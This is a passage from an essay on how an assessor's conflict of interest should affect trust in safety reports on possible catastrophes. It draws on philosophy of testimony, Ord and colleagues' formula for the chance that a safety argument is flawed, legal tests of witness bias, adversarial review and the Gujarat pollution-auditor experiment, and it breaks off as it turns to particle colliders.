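A logician might object that doubting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy, or the circumstantial ad hominem when the doubt is based on a person's situation. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, denies that the latter is a distinct fallacy. He summarises the textbook account of it as an opponent alleging that a self-interested motive or dogmatic bias lies behind the speaker's position.

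*Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (Walton, 2010) gives the example of a parent who warns a child that smoking is unhealthy. The child replies, "You smoke yourself." The child would be wrong to conclude that the warning is worthless, because any evidence the parent has about diseased lungs is as good as before, but he may be right to question the parent's sincerity. Walton therefore recommends asking whether the argument depends on the speaker's credibility, and whether the attack is meant to lower that credibility or to refute the conclusion.

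A conflict of interest doesn't quite fit Walton's definition, which requires a clash between what people advocate and what they do. A physicist who calls her experiment safe and wants to run it is consistent. Walton's questions are still the right ones to ask, because readers who can't check a safety report depend on its author's credibility, and the argument from conflict of interest only lowers that credibility. It would be a fallacy to conclude from the conflict that the calculation is wrong or that the project is dangerous.

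People do draw the stronger conclusions when only the modest one is justified. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that biases, particularly unconscious ones, can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. A newspaper article that mentions a scientist's shares in its opening line may damage her case more than the shares warrant.

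Policy Options describes a series of essays in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which Lisa Rosenbaum argued that much of the suspicion about ties between researchers and industry is unwarranted prejudice. But readers who lower their confidence in a report aren't treating its author unfairly. They aren't punishing her, and they don't owe any author a fixed amount of belief. The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that we may accept what people tell us without first gathering evidence that they are reliable, but even he makes an exception when we have stronger reasons not to. Rosenbaum's complaint has more force when a scientist would lose her post or her reputation because of the doubt. It would be unfair to punish her for a bias that nobody has shown she has, so it seems right to demand evidence about her own work in those cases.

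### If the argument is public, who wrote it?

One objection to the first premise, that readers rely on the assessor's word, is that they don't have to. Anyone can examine a published argument, and a valid proof remains valid even if a liar wrote it. Elliott (2014), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Criteria for Research Credibility*, describes a long-running debate over whether a financial conflict is a reason to be suspicious of research, or whether people should judge research on its scientific quality alone.

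The reply succeeds when readers can check the argument. Anyone who rejected Livermore's conclusion about burning nitrogen merely because the laboratory designed bombs would be ignoring published measurements. In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner treat an argument's strength as depending on both its content and the reliability of the person who offers it, with each affecting how much the other counts. On that approach, content can count for more as a reader becomes better able to judge it.

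Few readers of a catastrophic-risk assessment are in that position. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if people outside the specialty can't tell whether it is true, and he thinks such statements make up a large part of most expert arguments. Even when outsiders accept the evidence, they also have trouble judging how strongly it supports the conclusion.

Johnson observes that no amount of bias would persuade somebody that 2 + 2 = 5, but that a long chain of reasoning involves many judgement calls about assumptions and data, and a person's interests can bias each one. A short argument from familiar facts therefore deserves less of this kind of doubt than a long one, even if the same physicist wrote both.

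Publishing an assessment does little to help readers notice a scenario that the assessors left out. A reader who checks only the scenarios in the assessment is trusting that the assessors' list is complete.

A reader who can't follow the physics can still learn something by watching the experts argue. Goldman thinks an outsider can reasonably infer that one expert knows more than her opponent if she answers every objection and her opponent repeatedly fails to answer hers. He warns that fluency is a poor guide, because well-coached witnesses also sound well informed. The method also needs an opponent, and there may not be one if the experts in a field share a stake in the outcome.

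### What ten agreeing experts add

Most people who can't check a report would ask what other experts think. Suppose ten assessors all say "safe", and each would pass half of all dangerous projects and 99 per cent of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, a dangerous project has less than one chance in a thousand of getting past all ten. A reader who initially put the chance that the project is dangerous at 1 per cent should lower it to about one in 90,000. If the other nine assessors just follow the first, she should lower it only to about 0.5 per cent, more than 450 times higher.

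Goldman illustrates the general point with a guru whose thousand disciples repeat whatever he believes. Once we know what the guru believes, their agreement adds no evidence, even if he is usually right. The same is true of a second expert who isn't slavish, if she is just as likely to agree with the first when he is wrong as when he is right. Her agreement is further evidence if she would have caught at least some of his mistakes, perhaps because she ran her own experiment or tried hard to refute his reasons before accepting them.

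Experts in most fields form their opinions partly independently and partly by following others. Physicists enjoy correcting each other, but if they all hope for the same answer, they will tend to miss the same mistakes. Goldman regards a bias across a whole discipline as more serious than one person's financial interest, partly because outsiders find it harder to see. He suggests that a research community might habitually exaggerate the strength of its evidence to protect its funding. Outsiders can't detect this by checking credentials, since the people who award them belong to the same community.

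Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best guide to whether outsiders should trust her. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right has shown outsiders that she knows something. People who assess the risk of unprecedented catastrophes can't build up a record like this.

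Information about interests, by contrast, is relatively easy to get and for an outsider to understand. Goldman advises that if one of two disagreeing experts is clearly biased, the other is not, and we have nothing else to go on, we should trust the unbiased one more. That last condition is strict. Interests deserve attention here because better evidence is so often missing, and they should count for less whenever it is available.

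### The chance that the argument itself is flawed

So far the assessor's verdict has been a plain "safe". Many assessors give a number, and a very small number can seem to leave no room for doubt. Ord and colleagues argue that such a number answers a narrower question than readers suppose. If an assessor calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, that is the chance given that her argument is sound. Her calculation can't include the chance that the argument has an undetected flaw. To get the overall probability, readers need both possibilities:

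P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

- X means that the catastrophe happens, and P(X) is its overall probability.
- A means that the argument is sound, and P(A) is the probability that it is.
- ¬A means that the argument is not sound. P(¬A) is the probability of that, so P(A) and P(¬A) add up to 1.
- The upright bar means "given that". P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the figure in the assessor's report.
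- P(X|¬A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

In their example, the report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so they put the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand. They put the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw at one in a thousand too, since they think it unlikely even then. The first half of the formula, which covers the case where the argument is sound, comes to just under one in a billion. The second half, which covers the case where it is flawed, is a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

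Almost all of that total comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the assessor had calculated one in a trillion, the total would still have been one in a million, so reporting an even smaller risk may add nothing to a safety report's value. The correction matters only when the reported risk is very small. With the same chances of a flaw, a reported risk of 10 per cent would remain about 10 per cent.

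When the reported risk is one in a billion, the possibility of a flaw in the assessment raises the estimate, because the true risk could be much higher than reported but only very slightly lower. If an assessor had claimed that a disaster was almost certain, the same reasoning would lower the estimate.

To judge whether one in a thousand is a reasonable chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues start from the rate at which journals retract papers. That rate was only about 6 in 100,000 in a large biomedical database, but one statistical model gave an estimate of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Honest error accounted for 62 per cent of retractions between 1982 and 2002. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious error is probably higher than the rate of retraction. But physics may be less prone to error than medicine,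 and a team writing about the end of the world has unusual reason to be careful.

Johnson suggests a higher figure of one in ten or one in a hundred. The one in ten comes from a study of *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, which according to Ord and colleagues found errors in about 11 per cent of statistical results, largely of rounding and transcription. Few such errors would overturn a conclusion about whether the Earth survives, so one in ten seems too pessimistic for a careful report. Johnson also describes the chance of a flaw as a ceiling on the risk. A one-in-a-hundred chance that the argument is wrong means a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster only if disaster is certain whenever the argument is wrong.

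Serious people working on dangerous projects do make large mistakes. In the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, in March 1954, the designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers understood the theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. To explain the error, we don't need to suppose that anyone hoped for a low figure.

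The probability of disaster given a flaw, P(X|¬A), is much harder to estimate. If the argument fails for reasons unrelated to whether the danger is real, this probability is the risk that readers would have assumed without the report, which is the same kind of guess as the 1 per cent in the testimony example. Johnson goes further and calls the risk that an assessment is flawed unquantifiable. He may be right, but a reader who accepts the reported one in a billion as it stands is in effect assuming that the second half of the formula is nearly zero, which is also a guess and a much less plausible one.

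Ord and colleagues admit that their argument applies to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that readers should take reported figures at face value, there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk is one in a million. That chance alone contributes a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the reported one in a billion.

### What a conflict of interest adds

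The formula has no term for who wrote the report. Ord and colleagues do remark that wanting a particular result is a likely cause of bias in building models, as when an advocate wants to show that a technology is safe or a protester wants to show that it is dangerous. Linking conflicts of interest to the terms of the formula goes beyond their paper, and any mistake in doing so is not theirs.

An assessor's stake could raise the chance of a flaw, P(¬A). If readers think it raises that chance from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the overall risk in the example rises from about one in a million to about one in 100,000.

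An interest could also affect which kind of flaw remains. Only a flaw that understates the danger can hide a catastrophe. In the invented example of 1,000 draft assessments, the authors' own recheck left 25 understatements and 5 overstatements. Even-handed authors who removed the same number of errors would have left 15 of each. A report is equally likely to contain a flaw in both cases, but dangerous flaws are two-thirds more common in the first. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw rises in proportion, the overall risk rises from one in a million to about 1.7 in a million.

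That increase is small compared with the jump from one in a billion to one in a million, which would apply even if the assessor had no stake in the result. A tiny probability like this was never credible as an overall estimate, whoever produced it, so critics are wrong to treat a conflict of interest as the main reason to distrust it. The conflict matters more when readers have been relying on the assessor to keep the chance of a flaw low, and most when a sponsor chose her because it knew what she would conclude.

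Dividing the argument into theory, model and calculation helps to show where an interest would do most harm. The chance that the whole argument is sound is

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

where T means that the theory is adequate for the purpose, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculations are correct. P(M|T) is the chance that the model is adequate given that the theory is. Suppose that the theory and the calculations each have a 99.9 per cent chance of being right and the model has a 99 per cent chance. The argument as a whole then has about a 98.8 per cent chance of being sound, and most of the remaining 1.2 per cent comes from the model.

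A conflict of interest probably affects the theory behind an assessment least. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it, and impartiality would not have helped him. A conflict of interest can affect the calculations if assessors check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones, but a second person can usually repeat the calculations. It can more easily affect the choice of model, which involves many decisions with no single correct answer, so a reader with limited time should examine those decisions first.

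### Would this forbid dropping a pencil?

No argument is certain to be sound, so nobody can prove beyond all possible error that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the Earth. The end of the world would be an enormous loss, but if any possibility of it were reason enough not to act, we could never do anything.

Ord and colleagues answer that nobody has suggested a plausible way in which dropping a pencil could cause a catastrophe. As far as anyone can tell, *not* dropping it is just as likely to end the world, so the two imaginary risks cancel out. The formula also doesn't assign a one-in-a-million risk to everything. That result depended on a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if the safety argument failed, and the corresponding chance for a pencil is extremely small. Our confidence that pencils are safe also doesn't depend on a pencil-maker's report, so discounting the maker's word wouldn't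 reduce it.

Some physicists have used a version of the pencil objection against critics of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Johnson quotes Nima Arkani-Hamed telling the *New York Times* that there was a minuscule probability that the machine "might make dragons that might eat us up". Quantum mechanics does give tiny probabilities to absurd events, but Johnson replies that the critics had described a particular route to disaster, based on published theories about what the machine might produce. He adds that a tobacco company could say, just as truthfully, that quantum mechanics allows a cigarette to turn into a stick of dynamite, but that this would have no bearing on whether cigarettes cause cancer.

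Doubt is therefore reasonable when someone has described a possible route to catastrophe that informed people can't dismiss at once, and the public's confidence rests largely on the word of people with a stake. But somebody has to decide which routes are plausible enough to need an answer, and the people best able to decide are often the assessors themselves. A biased field could dismiss a real danger as fantasy, and its critics could make a fantasy sound plausible by adding technical detail. Outsiders can check whether the proposed mechanism appears in work written for other reasons before the argument about safety began, but that is only a rough guide.

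Refusing to go ahead can also be risky. Research on dangerous viruses, for example, might help prevent a pandemic as well as start one. When the alternatives have plausible dangers, readers can't decide what to do just by doubting one assessor's reassurance, and they have to be equally skeptical of the estimates of those dangers.

### When the critics have a stake too

The same arithmetic applies to warnings. Of the same 10,000 projects, 100 are dangerous. If an impartial assessor recognises 99 of the dangerous ones and raises a false alarm about 99 of the safe ones, her warning has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and readers who had assumed a 1 per cent risk should be very worried. A campaigner who recognises the same 99 dangers but also condemns half of the safe projects raises 4,950 false alarms, so his warning should raise readers' estimate of the risk only from 1 per cent to about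 2 per cent.

If an advocate who passes half of all dangerous projects says "safe" and this campaigner says "dangerous" about the same project, and their errors are independent, the two verdicts cancel exactly and readers are back at 1 per cent. Discounting both sides equally therefore leaves readers with whatever they believed at the start, and with 8 billion lives at stake, 1 per cent is far too high. This tends to hurt the advocate's case more, because she is usually the one who needs the reassurance in order to proceed. If readers had started at one in a trillion, it would hurt the campaigner's case more.

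People often discount only one side's evidence for conflicts of interest. Science-Based Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research* describes how people who falsely claim that vaccines cause autism have used the slightest appearance of a conflict to dismiss the evidence against them. Andrew Wakefield, a leading source of the claim, was himself accused of taking consulting fees from lawyers who were suing over vaccine injuries. Even discounting both sides fairly would be the wrong way to settle this dispute, because researchers with no tie to a manufacturer can compare autism rates in large numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated children.

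### Interested experts and ignorant outsiders

Disqualifying assessors for conflicts of interest might leave the assessment to people who know too little about the project to judge its risks. Johnson notes that a close-knit community of researchers at the edge of a science may have an effective monopoly on knowledge of it.

The argument for doubt doesn't support excluding interested experts, because it only justifies giving their judgments less weight. If an interested expert passes half of all dangerous projects, her verdict of "safe" still lowers the estimated risk from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. An impartial outsider might be equally good at recognising safe projects but miss 80 per cent of the dangerous ones because she doesn't know what to look for. Her verdict of "safe" would leave a risk of about 0.8 per cent. On those figures, readers should prefer the interested expert, and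 excluding her would make them less safe.

With other figures, the outsider would be the better choice. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices, so we can't rely on training alone to offset an interest. Experts do know the subject, but how much that knowledge helps depends on the task. It takes a nuclear physicist to determine how readily nitrogen nuclei react, but an outsider can notice that a team has spent three months on one scenario and one sentence on another, or ask who chose the team.

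Experts with a stake in a technology also know things that others can use without trusting their verdict. Teller raised the question of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air, and Bethe answered it. If the government had barred the bomb's designers from studying the question, it would have lost both men's contributions. A better arrangement, had secrecy allowed it, would have kept them both and had someone outside the project check the calculations.

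## How a suspicion of bias can be tested

A judge may have to decide whether a safety report is biased. If opponents sue to stop an experiment they fear will destroy the world, the judge probably can't follow the science, and most of the people who could explain it want the experiment to run. "Help is everywhere, but trustworthiness is in short supply," Johnson (2009) wrote of a judge in this position. His solution, which he later expanded, is for courts to examine the assessors and how they worked.

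Johnson argues that courts need not decline such cases for lack of a reliable figure for the risk, because they have judged for hundreds of years whether people took reasonable care, mostly without any figures. They can also act before anyone gets hurt. In 1946 an American appeals court overruled a judge who had refused to stop coal mining that might have made railway tracks subside. The court wrote, in a passage Johnson quotes, that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that principle would forbid the railway as well as the mine, since trains also put lives at risk. Johnson wants a method under which challengers and experimenters each win some cases.

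### Johnson's five factors

A court would start with the theory behind the assessment. Johnson suggests asking how new the theory is and how quickly it is changing. If theorists are still revising it every few years, a safety argument that relies on it deserves less confidence than one that needs only Newton's laws. An old scientific mistake, such as the belief that the stars were points of light on a sphere around the Earth, doesn't help a judge tell a dangerous experiment from a safe one.

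Scientists can also apply a good theory badly, so the next factor is the chance of faulty work. A judge can't redo the calculations, but she can ask how novel the model is, how many layers of assumption it has, where the data came from and how long the argument is. Ord and colleagues discuss an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing a flaw.

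Johnson's third factor is credulity and neglect, meaning believing good news too readily and ignoring warnings. People tend to assume that someone will find a cheap solution to a future problem, and they struggle to take a disaster seriously if they can't picture it. Experts do this too, so the court would look at the organisation's culture and who holds power in it. Johnson's example is the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003 after a piece of foam punctured its wing during launch. Managers had ignored engineers' concerns and several near misses on earlier flights. The investigators concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam".

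The fourth factor is lack of independence. The court would ask whether the assessors work for the project or would gain from it even if they work elsewhere.

The last factor is fraud. Johnson repeats a journalist's account of a physicist at CERN who presented invented data in the 1960s after an experiment had failed. He stresses that nothing suggests dishonesty in the laboratory's later safety work. One physicist's conduct decades ago is poor evidence about anyone else, and unless a challenger has evidence about the particular assessors, this factor would count equally against every laboratory. Johnson finds the same fault with general doubts about theory.

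He offers no formula for combining the factors and calls the process "a rough figuring". It also tests for more than bias, because an assessment could do badly on the factors of theory and faulty work even if its authors had nothing to gain. A poor result is therefore a reason to doubt the assessment, but not always to suspect the people who wrote it.

### How courts treat a witness's interest

Johnson compares the independence factor to the questions lawyers ask to show that a witness is biased. In *United States v. Abel* (1984), the defendant and a witness who supported him belonged to the same prison gang. The US Supreme Court decided that the jury could hear about their membership, even without proof that the witness had accepted the gang's beliefs. The Court defined bias as a relationship that might lead a witness to slant testimony "unconsciously or otherwise", and listed self-interest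 among its causes. A lawyer therefore has to show the tie, but not that it changed what the witness said.

Proof that a witness is biased makes the testimony count for less, but it doesn't decide the case. *Cross-Examination and Witness Bias in Attempted First Degree Murder* describes a trial in Washington State in which the judge stopped the defence from asking a witness for details of his agreement to act as a confidential informant. The state's supreme court ruled that this had violated the defendant's rights, but upheld the conviction because it was sure beyond a reasonable doubt that the error had made no difference. The conclusion of a safety report can also hold after a conflict of interest is discovered, if the case for safety doesn't depend on the interested person's word.

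A witness has to answer hostile questions in public, and the other side can call its own witnesses, but a physicist who signs a safety report may never face either.

### Would judges reward frivolous challengers?

Nearly every experiment at the frontier of science uses new theory and complicated models, and the people who run it are usually enthusiastic about it. A challenger could point this out without knowing any physics, and might impress a judge who knew none either. The laboratory could then lose months of work to an injunction, even if a higher court soon lifted it.

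Johnson's condition that experimenters must be able to win is a partial answer, but he doesn't say how strong a case a challenger needs. A sensible minimum would be a specific route to disaster that informed people can't dismiss at once. A judge could also order an independent review before considering a ban. In *How Not to Design Expert Bureaucracy*, Wagner (2025) proposes that courts give more deference to US agencies that have documented why their scientific work is reliable. She recognises that opponents might respond with abusive and one-sided lawsuits, but argues that the law can discourage them. A laboratory that had already paid for a serious outside review might deserve similar deference.

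Too few challenges may be a bigger problem than too many. Someone who sues to stop a dangerous experiment pays for the case, while everyone shares the benefit. Johnson mentions a proposal by the legal scholar Barry Furrow to pay lawyers in such cases from public funds. This would make it easier to bring serious cases, though probably frivolous ones as well.

### Comparing an expert's judgements across fields

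The other tests can be done outside court. In a cross-domain comparison, we check what experts say about the risks of their own work against what they say about similar risks elsewhere. Johnson's main example is the physicist Lisa Randall, who urged regulators to take unlikely financial disasters seriously but considered the risk from a collider negligible. If an expert applies a stricter standard to other people's projects than to her own and can't justify the difference, her stake becomes a more likely explanation.

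We can compare standards of proof in the same way. Johnson points out that particle physicists don't announce a new particle until the chance that random noise would produce such strong results is below about one in 3.5 million. A physicist who accepted much weaker evidence that an experiment was safe would need to explain the difference.

A scientist may have a good reason to treat the risk of a financial crisis differently from the risk of a planet being destroyed, since financial crises are much more common. A critic who searches everything a scientist has written will also find two sentences that seem to conflict. A fairer test would be to ask experts in two fields the same written questions about the risks in both.

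Suppose physicists worry about research on dangerous viruses more than virologists do, and virologists worry about colliders more than physicists do. Both groups might be too lenient about their own work, or too frightened of work they don't understand. People who know a field well but no longer depend on it could help us choose between these explanations. If they agree with the outsiders, ignorance can't fully explain the outsiders' worry. But some of them may have left because they were already worried, so their agreement wouldn't prove that the people still in the field are too lenient.

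### What would have stopped the project?

Before an assessment begins, someone can ask the assessor to write down which findings would lead her to recommend a delay or a cancellation. If she can't think of any, readers will learn nothing from her approval, because they could have predicted it. Kent criticises the attitude that every interesting experiment must go ahead and that a risk analysis exists to justify it. If the report is already finished, readers can ask what happened when an alarming result came up, and whether anybody had the authority to stop the work.

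An assessor who is asked what would change her mind could easily give a good answer without meaning it, by naming a finding so extreme that it would never occur. An honest assessor might say that nothing would change her mind because the evidence is already overwhelming, just as no experiment would persuade a competent engineer to advise against dropping a pencil.

A review panel's record is harder to fake than a promise, but we can learn much from it only after many decisions. A strict panel that rejects one project in ten on average would still approve 20 in a row about 12 per cent of the time, so 20 straight approvals are only weak evidence that a panel is lenient. The same strict panel would approve 50 in a row about 0.5 per cent of the time. After 50 straight approvals, we could be fairly sure that a panel rejects fewer than one in ten, though perhaps only because researchers no longer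 send it bad proposals.

### When the reasons change but the conclusion doesn't

If an assessor says that a project is safe because of A, and then learns that A is false, we would expect her to become less confident. If she immediately says that it is safe because of B, A may never have been her real reason. To test for this, a reviewer can collect every version of the safety case in date order and record each one's conclusion, its grounds, and why the authors dropped any earlier grounds. Johnson does this for the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists twice replaced their main argument about black holes between 1999 and 2008.

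People often find better arguments for things that are true. Physicists twice improved the argument that an atomic bomb couldn't ignite the air, for example, and the conclusion was right from the start. Their later work supported the earlier argument. It is more worrying when each argument fails and a new one for the same conclusion takes its place.

Assessors' behavior is most revealing after one argument for safety has failed and before they have found another. If they said then that the question was open again, or postponed the start of the experiment, their confidence apparently depended on the evidence. If they carried on as before, they either had other good reasons or would have believed the project was safe regardless of the evidence. Their letters and minutes from the time might show which, but outsiders rarely get to read them.

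### Findings against interest

A finding against interest is a conclusion that disadvantages the assessor. For example, a laboratory's staff might report that its machine needs another year of tests, or a campaigner might concede that one of the dangers he had publicised isn't real. Bias can't easily explain such findings, so they deserve more weight than conclusions that benefit the assessor.

The difference can be large. Suppose, as before, that 100 of 10,000 projects are dangerous. If an impartial assessor warns about 90 of the dangerous projects and 99 of the safe ones, about 48 per cent of her warnings are right. An assessor who wants projects to go ahead might warn about only 50 of the dangerous ones and, because she would also hate to raise a false alarm, only 10 of the safe ones. She misses 50 dangerous projects instead of 10, but about 83 per cent of her warnings are right.

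Readers can test a suspicion of bias by checking the assessor's past reports for conclusions that her employer or allies would have disliked. Finding several suggests that she is willing to report unwelcome conclusions. If there are none, that is weak evidence of bias, since she may not have reached any unwelcome conclusions to report.

Some admissions harm the person making them less than they seem to. Supporters of particle physics generally concede that it brings no return as an investment. Johnson cites the judge Richard Posner's observation that this apparent weakness is really a strength, because critics can't show that the costs exceed the benefits if nobody has put a value on the benefits. An assessor might also admit a small danger to seem frank about a large one. Readers therefore need to ask how much an admission actually harmed the person who made it.

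### Trying the method on smaller events

An estimate of catastrophic risk can't be checked by waiting for the catastrophe, but the method behind it may also predict smaller accidents. Ord and colleagues recommend comparing those predictions with what has happened. Suppose a method for estimating the chance of a disastrous leak also predicts an average of two minor leaks a year, or about ten over five years. If the records show 20, the method is probably wrong. If it were right and the leaks were independent, the chance of 20 or more would be only about three in a thousand.

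Estimates of very low probabilities can be tested in some cases. Ord and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's remark that nobody could run a lottery without getting probabilities below one in a million right. But a lottery can sell millions of tickets, and a laboratory may run a new kind of experiment only once, so the laboratory's estimate is harder to test.

A method could pass this test and still be wrong about large disasters. It might accurately predict how often laboratory workers prick themselves with needles but badly misjudge whether a virus would then spread through a city. The test works best when large disasters happen in the same way as small ones, only more severely. It also depends on honest records, and a laboratory that wants to look safe has a reason not to count minor accidents. A failed test shows that the estimate is unreliable, but not whether the people who made it were biased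 or merely mistaken.

### Replication and adversarial review

Other people can make a flaw less likely by redoing the work. Ord and colleagues regard this as the most effective remedy for many errors, and distinguish repeating a calculation from reaching the same answer with a different theory or model. Repeating the calculation will catch arithmetic mistakes, but a different model might also catch a bad assumption.

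Suppose two teams argue for the same conclusion, and each argument has a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw. If those chances are independent, both arguments will be flawed only about once in 110,000 cases. But if a tenth of each chance comes from an error both teams learned from the same textbook, both will be flawed about once in 3,300 cases. The second argument then makes the conclusion about ten times safer, instead of more than 300 times.

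Experts can share the same mistake. The American bomb test Castle Romeo, which followed Castle Bravo, also produced about three times its predicted yield, because its designers had made the same assumption about lithium-7. In 2007 a magnet unit for the Large Hadron Collider exploded during a test. The head of Fermilab, which had built the magnets, said that its engineers and four engineering reviews had all missed "some very simple balance of forces" in the design. Additional reviewers may add little if they read the same drawings with the same expectations as the first.

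Ord and colleagues take the idea of adversarial review from Calogero's *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* (2001). A "blue" team of experts tries to make an objective assessment, while a "red" team of devil's advocates tries to show that the project is dangerous. Each team criticises the other's work, then both revise their models and estimates, and they repeat this several times. The blue team should not defend the project, because readers would then have to choose between two biased reports.

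A red team can correct for uneven checking only if it has the same data as the blue team and enough time and money to do real analysis. Its members also need some assurance that a good argument against the project won't damage their careers. Without these, the red team has little chance of finding dangers, but the organisers can still say that it looked and found none.

An organiser could measure how hard the red team is looking by planting ten mistakes in a draft. If the team finds only three, its failure to find a real mistake is weak evidence that the draft has none. Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones, so even a score of nine out of ten could make the team look somewhat better than it is.

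Ord and colleagues think methods like these could often make an error hundreds or thousands of times less likely. They give no measurements to support this, and the estimate seems optimistic when both teams come from the same small field.

### Limits fixed in advance

An assessor who has calculated a risk can still decide that it is small enough. To prevent this, Kent recommends that people agree on the highest acceptable risk before anyone proposes a particular experiment. Well before the experiment starts, researchers should then find out whether they can guarantee that its risk is below the limit, and experts with no stake in the experiment should take part in the debate.

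Kent looks for a suitable limit in the British rules for disposing of solid nuclear waste. The yearly risk of serious harm to the people most exposed had to stay below one in 100,000, and operators had to keep reducing it until it was below one in a million. The accidents would typically kill fewer than ten people. He takes one in a million as the limit for killing about five and scales it to a world population of 6 billion, which gives a limit for killing everyone of about one in a million billion (10⁻¹⁵) a year. Counting future generations lowers it to about 10⁻²².

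Some people prefer a looser limit, known as the asteroid test, under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity. Kent estimates that chance at about one in a billion a year. He isn't persuaded by the test, because an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that many more die of natural causes.

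The asteroid test allows a risk a million times higher than Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵, so people setting a limit still have to argue about values. But they have that argument before they know which projects would pass.

Critics told Kent that strict limits ignore the benefits of research and would halt progress. He accepts that benefits might justify a risk that isn't negligible, as long as supporters make that case openly and don't call the risk negligible. He also thinks more theoretical work and cautious trial runs could substantially lower many bounds on risk.

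Ord and colleagues' formula raises a more serious difficulty. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the safety argument is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below one in a trillion to meet Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵. It is hard to see how anyone could establish that for a new technology. A government that adopted the limit would have to either ban many new technologies or accept calculations that leave out the chance of a flaw, and assessors with a stake in the technology would prefer the second.

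### When everyone competent has a stake

Replication, red teams and limits all work better with some disinterested experts, but there may not be any. Johnson cites the anthropologist Sharon Traweek, who found that particle physicists are such a close community that even those who don't know each other well want to know each other better.

Much of an assessment can be checked without a specialist in the field. Ord and colleagues recommend an interdisciplinary group, partly to consider how many expected deaths are acceptable and how to value future generations. A statistician can check the probabilities, and a historian of science can look up how often similar arguments have failed. Experts from an adjoining field can follow much of the technical argument, and their careers don't depend on the project. But they may have to learn the details from the people they are checking, and they may compete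 with those people for money, which would bias them against the project.

Organisers can also balance a panel by appointing both people who would gain from the project and people who would lose from it. If such a panel agrees on a step in the argument, one side has probably conceded something it would have liked to dispute. The panel's disagreements show outsiders which steps depend on judgement.

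A review has to be balanced in practice, because an agency can follow a procedure that looks open and balanced and still hear mostly from one side. Wagner describes how US agencies that protect health and the environment invite comments on their scientific work, expecting critics to catch mistakes, but almost all the comments come from the industries that the agencies regulate. Political officials also control which outside scientists review the work.

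### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A sponsor that chooses and pays its own assessor can influence the result without giving any instructions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when the sponsor no longer chooses or pays the assessor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who reported on their pollution. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher.

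The researchers ran a two-year field experiment. Some plants kept the usual system. At the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had their reports checked. These auditors could no longer lose a customer by reporting bad news, and they risked being caught if they hid it.

Duflo and colleagues found that the new system made auditors report more truthfully. The share of plants that auditors falsely reported as meeting the pollution standards fell sharply. The plants responded to the more accurate reports by reducing their emissions.

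The researchers compared plants with and without the new system, so they could attribute the difference to the system, which is usually impossible in studies of company-funded research. But they changed several things together, so we can't tell from the overall result how much came from the random assignment, the central payment or the checks. The old system also seems to have involved knowing falsehood rather than honest misjudgement.

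The experiment still gives a good reason not to let a laboratory choose and pay the people who assess its safety. The laboratory could instead pay into a fund, and an outside body could draw assessors by lot from a list of competent people and pay them the same fee whatever they concluded. This would stop the laboratory from picking people whose views it already knew. It would do less about an interest shared by the whole field, because everyone on the list might want the project to go ahead.

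The false reports in Gujarat also suggest a danger in fixed limits. Once everyone knows the highest acceptable risk, an assessor with a stake in the result knows what figure to aim for. If one report after another put the risk just below the limit, readers would have reason to suspect bias.

Checking would be much harder than in Gujarat, where someone could return to a factory and measure its emissions again. Nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe. Checkers could still repeat the calculations and remeasure some of the quantities in them, as physicists did with nitrogen's reaction rate, but no measurement would reveal a scenario that the assessors had left out.

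## Particle accelerators

Colliders are a good case for these tests because particle physicists have published their safety arguments and outsiders have examined them since 1999. Colliders are also a clear example of a whole field having a stake in the answer, since nearly everyone who can follow the physics would like the machines to run.

### Strange matter and black holes

A collider sends two beams of particles around a ring in opposite directions, at almost the speed of light, and steers them into each other. Some of the collision energy turns into new particles. Most are ordinary, but a few may be of kinds nobody has seen, which is why physicists keep wanting more powerful machines. Two colliders have caused most of the alarm. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, started up in 2000 and mostly collided gold nuclei. The Large Hadron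 Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, first ran in 2008 and mostly collides protons.

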